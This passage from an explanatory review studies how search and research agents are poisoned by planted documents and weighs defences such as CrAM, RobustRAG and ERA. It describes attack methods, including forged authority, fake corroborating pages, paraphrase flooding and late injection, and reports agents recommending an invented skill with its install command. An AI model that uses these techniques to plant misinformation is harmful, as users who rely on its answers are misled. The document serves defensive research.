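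People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. They worked on only 50 questions from one of the four webs, and they may have remembered some answers because the same questions appeared in both conditions. The scores are good evidence that the questions were answerable, and Shah and Ozgur present them as that rather than as a general comparison of people and models.

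The models date from 2025 or earlier, and because the setting was invented, they could not draw on what they had learned in training. On a familiar subject, an agent might notice that a claim contradicts that knowledge. The invented setting is closer to searches about a new law or an obscure company, where an agent depends entirely on what it finds.

### False conclusions in research reports

A deep research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and invented a false conclusion for each. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian had a setting that solved the problem automatically, and that 92% of research groups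 in the field had adopted it.

A language model wrote documents supporting each false conclusion, and 5,933 of them passed the researchers' checks. The researchers inserted some of these into the web search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. An agent's report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The model that judged the reports agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

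Without false documents, no report reached the false conclusion, as expected, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same software setting by chance. With one false document available, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it. The average was 61.0% with three false documents and 58.3% with five.

A false claim that a program has a certain setting is hard to check because there may be no page stating that the setting doesn't exist. The agent would have to look in the program's own documentation and treat the missing entry as evidence. Benchmarks may not reveal that an agent skipped this check because, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), none yet covers every step from a claim to its citation, the passage cited and the reliability of the source.

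The researchers then varied the documents and how the agents encountered them. The table shows the average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| What varied | Results |
|---|---|
| Authority of the named institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Academic paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social post 37.5% |
| Stage at which the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
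| Position in the search results | Front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |

Papers were the most persuasive style, although anyone can imitate their format as easily as a source's name.

Further searching seems to give agents some protection against false documents. Agents that encountered the documents in their first search adopted the false conclusion less than half as often as agents that encountered them at the end. The later searches presumably gave them other evidence to use, or pushed the false documents out of the material they kept. But many reports still contained a false conclusion from the first search.

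Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial product. They could not control its search results, so they supplied the false documents as files and left its web search on. It adopted the documents' conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was 8% when the three documents came from low-authority institutions. An agent has some reason to trust files that its user supplies, so these rates may not apply to pages it finds for itself.

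### Recognising a false document and using it anyway

Before the experiment, five models with web search checked the 5,933 documents, and each classified all of them as misleading. Three of those models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, also ran the open-source agents. A model could therefore reject a document when asked about it directly, yet adopt its conclusion while researching a report.

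The verdict was unanimous by design, because the researchers revised any document that a verifier accepted and kept only those that all five rejected. It therefore does not show that these models detect every false document, and a model that rejected everything would have passed the same test. But the selection does make it harder to attribute the agents' failures to inability, since their own models had rejected every document in the experiment.

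A verifier is given one document and asked whether its claims are real, while an agent is given a research question and a stream of search results and must decide for itself which claims to check. If the agent fails, it may never have checked the document, or it may have checked and drawn the wrong conclusion.

The *DRNoise* experiment separates these explanations better because its researchers controlled which evidence the model saw. One of its 100 questions asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Supplier codes, certificate dates and arrival times are in separate records. Two sets of records lead to the correct answer, Brindle Components, but no single record states it. In the second condition, the researchers added one trade-publication review that named Orison Fabrication instead.

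| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that became the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, answered only 13% correctly without the false document, too few to judge its resistance.

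The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the false document and all the records for each question at once, so it did not need to search. It answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 12 in the comparable search run. In that search run, it had switched to the false answer on 68 questions that it could answer when the false document was absent. Since it missed only nine questions when it had all the records, it must have answered at least 59 of those 68 correctly. For most of its failures, the model could therefore weigh the evidence once it had it. The model also no longer had to work out which documents mattered, so the improvement may not come only from skipping the search.

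### Stopping at the first direct answer

GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per question without the false document and 4.5 with it. It always found at least one true record, but it found a complete set for only 16 questions with the false document, compared with 45 without it. The false document contained an answer in one sentence, and the agent often stopped searching before it had enough records to test that answer.

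A simplified case in *DRNoise* explains why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose that disproving a false claim takes m more searches, and before each one the agent stops with probability s and repeats the claim. Even if it always answers correctly after completing the searches, it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20% and m is 4, this is 59%. Raising the limit from 10 searches to 100 makes no difference, because the agent ends the search itself.

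Search agents sometimes find evidence against an answer and give that answer anyway. In one run, an agent had to identify the supplier with a current certificate and three punctual deliveries in April. By its seventh search, it had records showing that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 arrived at 12:06, and that another supplier met every condition. The lateness record came up again in the ninth search, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

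The test is harsh in one respect, because the false answer was stated outright while the agent had to work out the true one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. On the web, the true answer is often stated directly too. If most pages are accurate, an agent that accepts direct answers will usually be right, so the habit saves time but causes occasional errors.

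Copies of a claim can also lead an agent to stop searching. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times. The study added eight paraphrases of a false claim and left the passage with the correct answer in place. The paraphrases overturned 58 to 73% of the answers that agents had got right without them.

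Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches with the original corpus and 1.89 with the eight false paraphrases added. Adding eight paraphrases of the true claim instead lowered the average almost as much, to 1.91. The agent seems to have stopped searching because it had found an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

Adding more paraphrases also made agents less likely to find the original source. They found it in 53 to 72% of runs with one paraphrase, but in only 20 to 31% with eight. With eight, agents followed the false claim 70 to 85% of the time if they had not found the original and 25 to 34% if they had. Finding the original probably helped, though some of this difference may arise because agents find it more often on easier questions.

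Yang and colleagues also compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, which *RAG-Stress* did not do. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to search, rewarding it only for correct final answers. With eight paraphrases, the untrained model gave up 61% of its correct answers for the false claim, compared with 63 to 69% after training. In this experiment, training somewhat strengthened an existing tendency to follow false claims. It had a larger effect on how often the model declined to answer. When the researchers deleted the evidence needed to answer a question, the untrained model declined 47% of the time and the trained one only 3 to 14%.

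### Recommendations based on planted pages

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often this kind of manipulation works. They wrote 44 questions asking for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, then inserted fake pages into real Google results. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the invented product or service. The average success rate across 13 models was 13.4%, much lower than in the other experiments. Rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3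 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%.

The low average partly reflects weak attacks, such as text hidden in a page's code, which almost never worked. The attacks that imitated corroboration were much more successful:

| Planted material | Average success |
|---|---|
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

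The last attack led Gemini 3.5 Flash to recommend the invented brand in 75.0% of cases. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, increasing the number of apparently independent pages from one to three raised the success rate from 39% to 77%, while repeating the same source made little difference. Ignoring copies is correct by the Bayesian standard, but the agent wrongly treated pages as independent because they looked different.

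The task probably also made the invented product easier to resist. Real search results contain established products, so an agent can answer well without it. In the supplier example, the agent had to combine several records to find an alternative to the false answer.

Models that searched more were not consistently more resistant to the planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.36 searches per case and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.31, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.90 but recommended the invented brand in 9.1% of attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied more on memory, while Claude often identified the planted pages as a possible coordinated campaign.

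Neither approach worked everywhere. In a smaller test, the researchers asked for add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With no fake pages in the search results, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. With fake pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented skill in all 10 cases and gave the command to install it. On a wider set of 18 cases, GPT-5.5 accepted the invented skill in 16.

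GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from spring 2026, are the newest models with individual results in these experiments. Later models may do better, but Claude and Gemini differ so much that it is unsafe to predict a model's resistance to misinformation from its release date.

### Position in the search results

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents trust the first result because it is first, but they tested the false article only in that position. Experiments that varied the position give the hypothesis little support. In the test of deep research agents, moving the false documents from the front of the results to the back lowered the adoption rate by only 1.7 points. When Chen and colleagues used three apparently independent pages, the success rate was 77.3% with the pages at the top of the results, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. There were only about 44 cases per position,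 so these differences could easily be due to chance.

These results may not transfer to *Synthetic Web*. Chen and colleagues' agents received the text of most results along with the titles. Shah and Ozgur's agents saw only titles and snippets and had to choose which articles to open, a choice for which the first position could matter more. Repeating the *Synthetic Web* experiment with the false article in fifth place would test this.

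Rank still matters at the cutoff, because much of the harm from the eight paraphrases in *EchoSpec* came from pushing the original source below third place.

### Telling agents to check

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to make DeerFlow check its evidence. The first was an instruction, added to the task, to treat information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it, and to qualify or omit claims with weak support. The second was a review of the finished report by another agent running on the same model. For each important claim, this agent searched for evidence, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim. The table gives the range across the three models.

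| Check | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Second agent after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both checks helped, but the results depended heavily on the model. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57% with the instruction alone, 58% with the second agent alone, and 62% with both. With 100 tasks, that increase could be due to chance. But the second agent searched the same results as the first, including the false documents, so it could mistake the original false source for corroboration.

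An instruction to verify works better when it describes the form the false document takes. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching "to confirm" raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Another version, which warned that summaries might state an answer directly and told the agent to check them against the underlying records, raised the score to 67. But people writing instructions for real systems usually won't know what form the false document will take.

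Searching for confirmation can also turn up another copy of the same claim. *FALCA* (2026) describes a second agent that attacks the first agent's answer and looks for refuting evidence before supporting evidence.

To study what agents do after checking a claim, Bi and colleagues gave ten agents shopping questions and mixed pages promoting invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real pages. They recorded whether each agent saw a fake brand, treated it as a candidate, found new evidence from an independent page, and finally recommended the brand. Agents that searched step by step resisted the fake brands better than models that received all the retrieved pages at once. A cautious prompt also made agents look up independent evidence more often. But agents that had already treated a fake brand as a candidate rarely dropped it after finding that evidence.

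## Methods that make a model resist false documents, and what they cost

A system should accept documents that correct a model's outdated memory and reject those that contradict a correct one, but the two can look exactly alike. If a model learned that the Kellmere Bridge opened in 1932, a retrieved document that gives the year as 1937 could be false, or it could reflect a correction historians made after the model's training ended. A method that makes a model less likely to accept documents can therefore make it reject updates along with falsehoods.

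### Strengthening a document's influence

One well-known method pushes in the other direction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed context-aware decoding for models that cling to old facts. In their example, the model LLaMA reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that it has won two. Their method scores each possible next word twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combines the results:

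new score = (1 + a) · score with document − a · score without document

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The table shows the formula applied to the invented bridge scores used earlier.

| | Score of 1932 | Score of 1937 | Probability of 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| With the page | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| With the page, a = 1 | 3 | 8 | Over 99% |
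| With the page, a = −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 27% |

At a = 1, the method turns a likely error into a nearly certain one. The last row uses a negative value, which Shi and colleagues did not propose, to show that the same formula could also protect the model's memory. But any value of a has the same effect on a true update as on a falsehood, because the formula does not account for whether the page is right.

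In tests, the method made LLaMA-30B more likely to give the answer in a passage, whether that answer was true or false, and the gain was larger for false answers. One test used the passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped names, and counted the substituted name as correct. LLaMA-30B gave that name 9.6% of the time normally and 37.7% with a = 1. With the original passages, its correct answers rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. For FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on these questions, accuracy with the original passages fell slightly, from 85.5% to 82.5% in the 11-billion-parameter version.

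Shi and colleagues say the method is meant to override old knowledge with "reliable and trusted information". This is sensible when summarising an article or answering from a current manual. But someone still has to establish that the information is reliable, and the model has to do two calculations for every word it writes.

### When resistance is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when an operator should accept a loss of updates in exchange for fewer false answers. Consider only the questions on which the document and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right. Let f be the share of these in which the document is false. Suppose a defence lowers the rate of harmful override by h percentage points and the rate of beneficial correction by b points. The change in accuracy on these questions is

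change = f · h − (1 − f) · b

Suppose a defence raises accuracy by 40 points when the retrieved document is false and lowers it by 20 points when the document is true. If half the documents are false, overall accuracy rises by 10 points. If only a fifth are false, the defence prevents 8 errors in every hundred questions but causes 16, so accuracy falls by 8 points. The gains and losses are equal when a third are false.

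An operator therefore needs h, b and an estimate of f for the system's own documents. Most tests of defences add false documents to every question and report overall accuracy. Such tests can show that a defence works under attack, but not whether it would help a system whose documents are mostly sound.

### Credibility scores inside attention

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, try to avoid the trade-off by treating each document differently. Their method needs a credibility score for every retrieved document, which it converts to a weight between 0 and 1:

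weight = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Selected attention heads then multiply their attention to each document's words by that document's weight, and rescale the result so that their total attention stays the same. Suppose the county archive's page scores 9, a page about the bridge's steelwork scores 7 and the local-history page scores 1. Their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the selected heads give no attention to the local-history page.

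The attention heads that copy answers from the context are the natural ones to change. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with one false document each, made one head at a time ignore that document, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. They used another 100 questions to decide how many of the highest-ranked heads to change. Llama 3 8B answered 36.9% of Natural Questions items correctly with only the selected heads changed, compared with 22.4% with all 1,024 heads changed.

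In the main test, each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false article in the style of a news report, written by GPT-3.5. Llama 3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the Wikipedia passages alone and 36.8% after the false article joined them. When GPT-3.5 also supplied the credibility scores, the results were:

| Use of the scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
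| Tell the model the scores | 49.5% |
| Remove low-scoring documents | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 62.2% |

CrAM probably worked better than removing passages because the credibility scores were imperfect. With removal, a wrong score could mean losing a useful passage entirely, whereas CrAM leaves the text in the prompt and changes only some of the attention heads.

The false articles may have been easier to resist than ordinary errors. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 did better with the false article and CrAM (36.9%) than with no false article and no defence (33.1%) when the researchers supplied correct scores. Deng and colleagues suggest this happened because many of the articles named the right answer in order to deny it, for example by stating that the first Nobel laureate in physics was Einstein and not Röntgen. A page that just gives the wrong year doesn't show the model the right one.

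CrAM also weights documents only relative to one another, so it cannot represent a set that is all bad or all good. If three false pages score 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, the third gets a weight of 1, the same as a trustworthy page would. If three accurate pages score 8, 9 and 10, the first gets a weight of 0. The tests used up to three false articles but always included four Wikipedia passages, so false documents were never in the majority. The researchers also did not measure beneficial correction separately. Operators need access to the model's attention weights, which rules out models available only through an API.

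### Scores for single facts

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *ReliableRAG* for questions that require combining facts from several documents. It scores individual facts, because a document can be wrong about one thing and still be right about everything else.

First, a language model breaks each document into triples, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kellmere Bridge, opened in, 1937). A second model, the evaluator, gives each triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes two worked examples: the claim that Einstein was the first Nobel laureate in physics scores 0, and the claim that Röntgen was scores 10. The system then ranks the triples by

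reliability = α · relevance + (1 − α) · credibility

where relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the triple and the question. A third model links the highest-ranked triples into chains, and the generator answers from the best chains.

The researchers got the most balanced results at α = 0.4. Suppose the false triple about 1937 has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.1, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its reliability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.42. A true triple about the steelwork, with a relevance of 0.4 and a credibility of 1, scores 0.76 and ranks above it. This improves on a retriever that considers only relevance, which would rank the false triple first. But if 1937 were a recent correction and the evaluator's information were out of date, the formula would lower the triple's rank in the same way.

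Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with one false document per question in the main comparison. They ran it once with scores that reflected which documents were false and once with scores from the evaluator. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B from both papers, as the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Defence and questions | No false document, no defence | One false document, no defence | Defence with correct scores | Defence with a model's scores |
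|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| CrAM, HotpotQA | 49.9 | 19.3 | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG, HotpotQA | 49.9 | 19.3 | 53.4 | 40.3 |

With correct scores, both defences recovered more than the accuracy lost to the false document. A model can therefore use good credibility judgments, but a live system has nobody to supply them. With the evaluator's scores, ReliableRAG recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on HotpotQA, and CrAM recovered less than half.

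The evaluator's mistakes explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues measured how well its scores separated Wikipedia material from false documents, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a random item from Wikipedia scores higher than a random item from a false document. The evaluator achieved 0.86 for whole documents and 0.67 for triples, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The figure for triples is somewhat too low, because false documents also contain true statements, and the measure counts a high score for one of these as a mistake. Still, a single fact gives an evaluator less information to judge by than a full page does.

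The evaluator was prompted to judge each triple from its "internal knowledge, reasoning, and inference", so the credibility score comes largely from another model's memory. An evaluator that learned the date 1932 will rightly give 1937 a low score. But an evaluator whose training ended before July 2026 would probably also give a low score to the true statement that Andy Burnham is Britain's prime minister. On a subject it has learned nothing about, an evaluator can judge only whether a claim sounds plausible, and the most damaging falsehoods sound plausible.

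The tests would not have revealed much of this problem, because the questions and accurate documents came from established Wikipedia datasets, whose facts the evaluator had probably seen in training. The main comparison includes ReliableRAG's results only with a false document present, so it doesn't show how much the method hurts performance when every document is accurate. A further test raised the number of false documents to three per question, but each question already had 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents.

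Preparing the triples takes many calls to a language model. An operator can do this in advance for a fixed corpus, but a system that searches the open web would have to do it after each search. But the triples also shorten the final prompt. On HotpotQA, they reduced the retrieved material in Llama 3's prompt from an average of 580 tokens to 156.

### Counting answers from separate documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that doesn't use credibility scores. The model answers from each passage separately, so a false passage can affect only its own answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

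For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a vote. Suppose it uses ten passages, two of them planted by an attacker. Of the eight genuine passages, five give 1932, two give 1937 and one gives no date. The two planted passages can raise the total for 1937 only to four, so 1932 still wins, whatever the attacker writes in them. In general, the result is secure if the leading answer's margin among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

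Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts key words and phrases from each answer and counts each at most once per answer, so a planted passage can't raise a keyword's count through repetition. With ten answers and the default settings, a keyword is kept if it occurs in at least two answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, listed alphabetically, without seeing the passages again. A second version adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word after reading each passage. No probability can exceed 1, so a single passage can add at most 1 to a word's total.

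These limits make a guarantee possible. For a given question, the researchers work out every answer that an attacker could cause by planting a certain number of passages with any content. They certify the question if all of those answers are correct. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which tests against known attacks can't establish.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B with the keyword version, ten passages and one planted passage. Each dataset contributed 100 questions.

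| | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 8% | 30% |
| RobustRAG, no attack | 71% | 61% |
| RobustRAG, during a PoisonedRAG attack | 72% | 64% |
| RobustRAG, guaranteed against any attack | 38% | 26% |

The undefended system scored 69% on RealtimeQA without an attack and 16% during the PoisonedRAG attack, so the defence was highly effective there without reducing accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is much lower than the accuracy the system achieved in practice. On Natural Questions, it is slightly below the 30% that Mistral-7B scored without documents, which planted passages could not affect. An operator who cared only about the worst case would therefore do as well on those questions without retrieval.

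The guarantee requires useful, accurate passages to outnumber the malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. When five of the ten passages were malicious, the guarantee fell to zero. The condition fails in a data void, where the local-history page may be the only one with a date. It can also fail without an attacker if several sites have copied the same mistake, because the system counts each copy as a separate vote.

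Voting can also make the system reject a single correct page, for the same reason that it protects against a single false one. These tests did not measure that effect. Suppose that soon after Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, nine of the ten retrieved pages were older and still named Starmer. RobustRAG would have rejected the one correct page as surely as it would an attack. Dates on the pages could help, but Xiang and colleagues exclude them because an attacker can forge them. The rise from 8% to 71% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, shows that the method can still supply facts the model lacks, at least when several passages agree on them.

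Answering from each passage separately also makes it harder to combine facts. In the earlier supplier test, no single record identified the company that met every condition. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer, and they suggest splitting harder questions into parts. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the undefended system.

### Treating memory as another document

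RobustRAG mostly leaves the model's own knowledge out of the count. *Astute RAG* (2024) includes it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the method in three stages:

1. Before it sees any documents, the model writes down what it remembers about the question as one or more short passages.
2. The software labels every passage as either remembered or retrieved. The model identifies which passages agree, which conflict and which are irrelevant or unreliable, and repeats this step to refine the result.
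3. The model writes an answer from each group of agreeing passages, then chooses between the answers. It considers where the passages came from, whether different sources confirm each other, how often a claim occurs, how thorough the information is and how confident it feels.

For the bridge, the model would write a passage that gives 1932 and put it in a different group from the local-history page. The prompt would then contain the correct year, which could matter a great deal because models can copy from a passage even when a false document has weakened their recall. The false document also can't influence the passage, because the model writes it first.

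The method has no outside source for judging credibility, and false documents can easily meet several of its criteria. Copies make a claim more frequent, and a fluent fabrication can be more thorough than a brief, accurate entry. If most of the retrieved pages give 1937, the remembered passage is the only one that disagrees, and the outcome depends on how much weight the model gives it. When the model has no information about the subject, it may make up a passage, which is then compared with the retrieved ones as if it were evidence. Passages recalled from outdated training data are treated the same way.

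*Astute RAG* describes a method meant to resist false documents while keeping the benefit of retrieval when the documents are reliable. The paper examines how far retrieved documents and the model's memory can correct each other, and reports better results than the comparison methods at different levels of retrieval quality. The method works through prompts, so it requires no training or access to the model's weights, but the model has to write and reread much more text before it answers.

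### Training a model to answer or decline

All the methods so far produce an answer from whatever is available. Sometimes the better response is to decline. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train models to make this choice by sorting questions into four groups:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
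| Model doesn't know it | Answer from the passages | Decline |

To decide whether a model could answer a question from memory, the researchers asked it several times without documents and checked how often it was right. They used GPT-4o to check whether the passages contained the answer. They then trained the model to prefer the response in the table over alternatives such as an error taken from the passages or an unnecessary refusal. For questions in the bottom-right group, the training discouraged even correct answers, since these could only be lucky guesses.

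ERA also measures disagreement between memory and context. Two small components added to the model estimate whether the question has support in the passages. One works from the model's internal state with the passages in the prompt, and the other from its state without them. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported" (S), "unsupported" (U) and uncertainty. The conflict score is

conflict = S_memory · U_context + U_memory · S_context

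If the memory component assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the context component assigns 0.1 and 0.6, the conflict score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.43. Training gives extra weight to examples with a high score, unless the context component is very uncertain. Because the score compares estimates of support and not the answers themselves, it stays low when both components treat a question as supported, even if the model's stored answer is 1932 and the page gives 1937.

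This test reports separately how well models resist unhelpful passages and how well they use helpful ones, which the tests of CrAM, ReliableRAG and RobustRAG do not. The second measure is close to beneficial correction because it covers only questions the model could not answer from memory. The table compares ERA with DTA, an earlier training method, and with a simple rule that makes a model decline to answer when the average probability of the words in its answer is too low.

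| Model and method | Correct when only memory had the answer | Correct when only the passages had it | Unanswerable questions declined | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple rule | 56.8% | 39.2% | 31.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 51.0% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 50.4% | 36.7% | 75.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, simple rule | 30.3% | 22.1% | 5.0% | 56.4% |
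| Qwen3 8B, DTA | 38.0% | 31.9% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 60.6% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 71.5% |

ERA had the best balance for both models, by the researchers' combined score. With Qwen, it was better than DTA at using both memory and passages, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. With Llama, its main advantage was in declining unanswerable questions, but the simple rule did better than ERA in the first two columns. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that about half of the questions Llama declined after ERA training had an answer in its memory or in the passages.

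Most of the unhelpful passages in this test were Wikipedia extracts that lacked the answer. Learning to ignore such a passage is easier than learning to reject one that clearly states a wrong answer. Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen on news events from 2010 to 2025, using real articles and copies with altered names. ERA's score for answers was twice DTA's, but the scores combine both kinds of article, so they don't show how often the model relied on an altered one. The test also didn't vary the share of false passages.

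### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, including how they should handle retrieved text. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat web pages, files and other tool outputs as untrusted by default. A model should treat an instruction in a web page as information about the page, not as a command. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for instructions in documents and search results.

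This rule defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a page, such as an order to reveal the user's data. It doesn't help with the local-history page, which contains a false date but no instruction, so a model that follows the rule perfectly can still answer 1937.

Both companies also address false claims, though in more general terms. OpenAI told NPR that its rules call for evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to trust the output of an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but asks it to be sceptical of content from low-quality websites. This is closer to how a careful reader behaves than a fixed preference for either documents or memory. But the model has to identify the low-quality websites itself, which it can't do if the prompt omits their publishers. The rules describe what the companies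 intend, so only tests can show how closely a model follows them.

### Choosing the corpus

An operator can also screen out false documents before they enter the corpus. People can then judge credibility from evidence missing from the model's prompt, such as a publisher's record of corrections, the original council minutes or a phone call to the county archive. For the bridge, an editor could check the date once and correct the page, which would protect every later answer without making the model rely less on documents.

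Curation has the same trade-off. A strict list of approved publishers keeps out the local-history page, but it also keeps out a small site that is the first to report a correction. A narrow corpus can also become outdated, so someone has to remove old documents as well as add new ones. Approved publishers also make mistakes, as with the false report of a Chinese cargo plane in Iran.

Good sources are also easier to find for some places and languages than for others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles based on false claims about different countries, in eight languages. A fact-checking step that used retrieved documents reduced how often the models complied by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to good information. Writing an article on request differs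 from answering a question, but a curated corpus would have the same gaps. When it contains no reliable document on a subject, the operator must let the system search the open web, let the model answer from memory, or have it decline.
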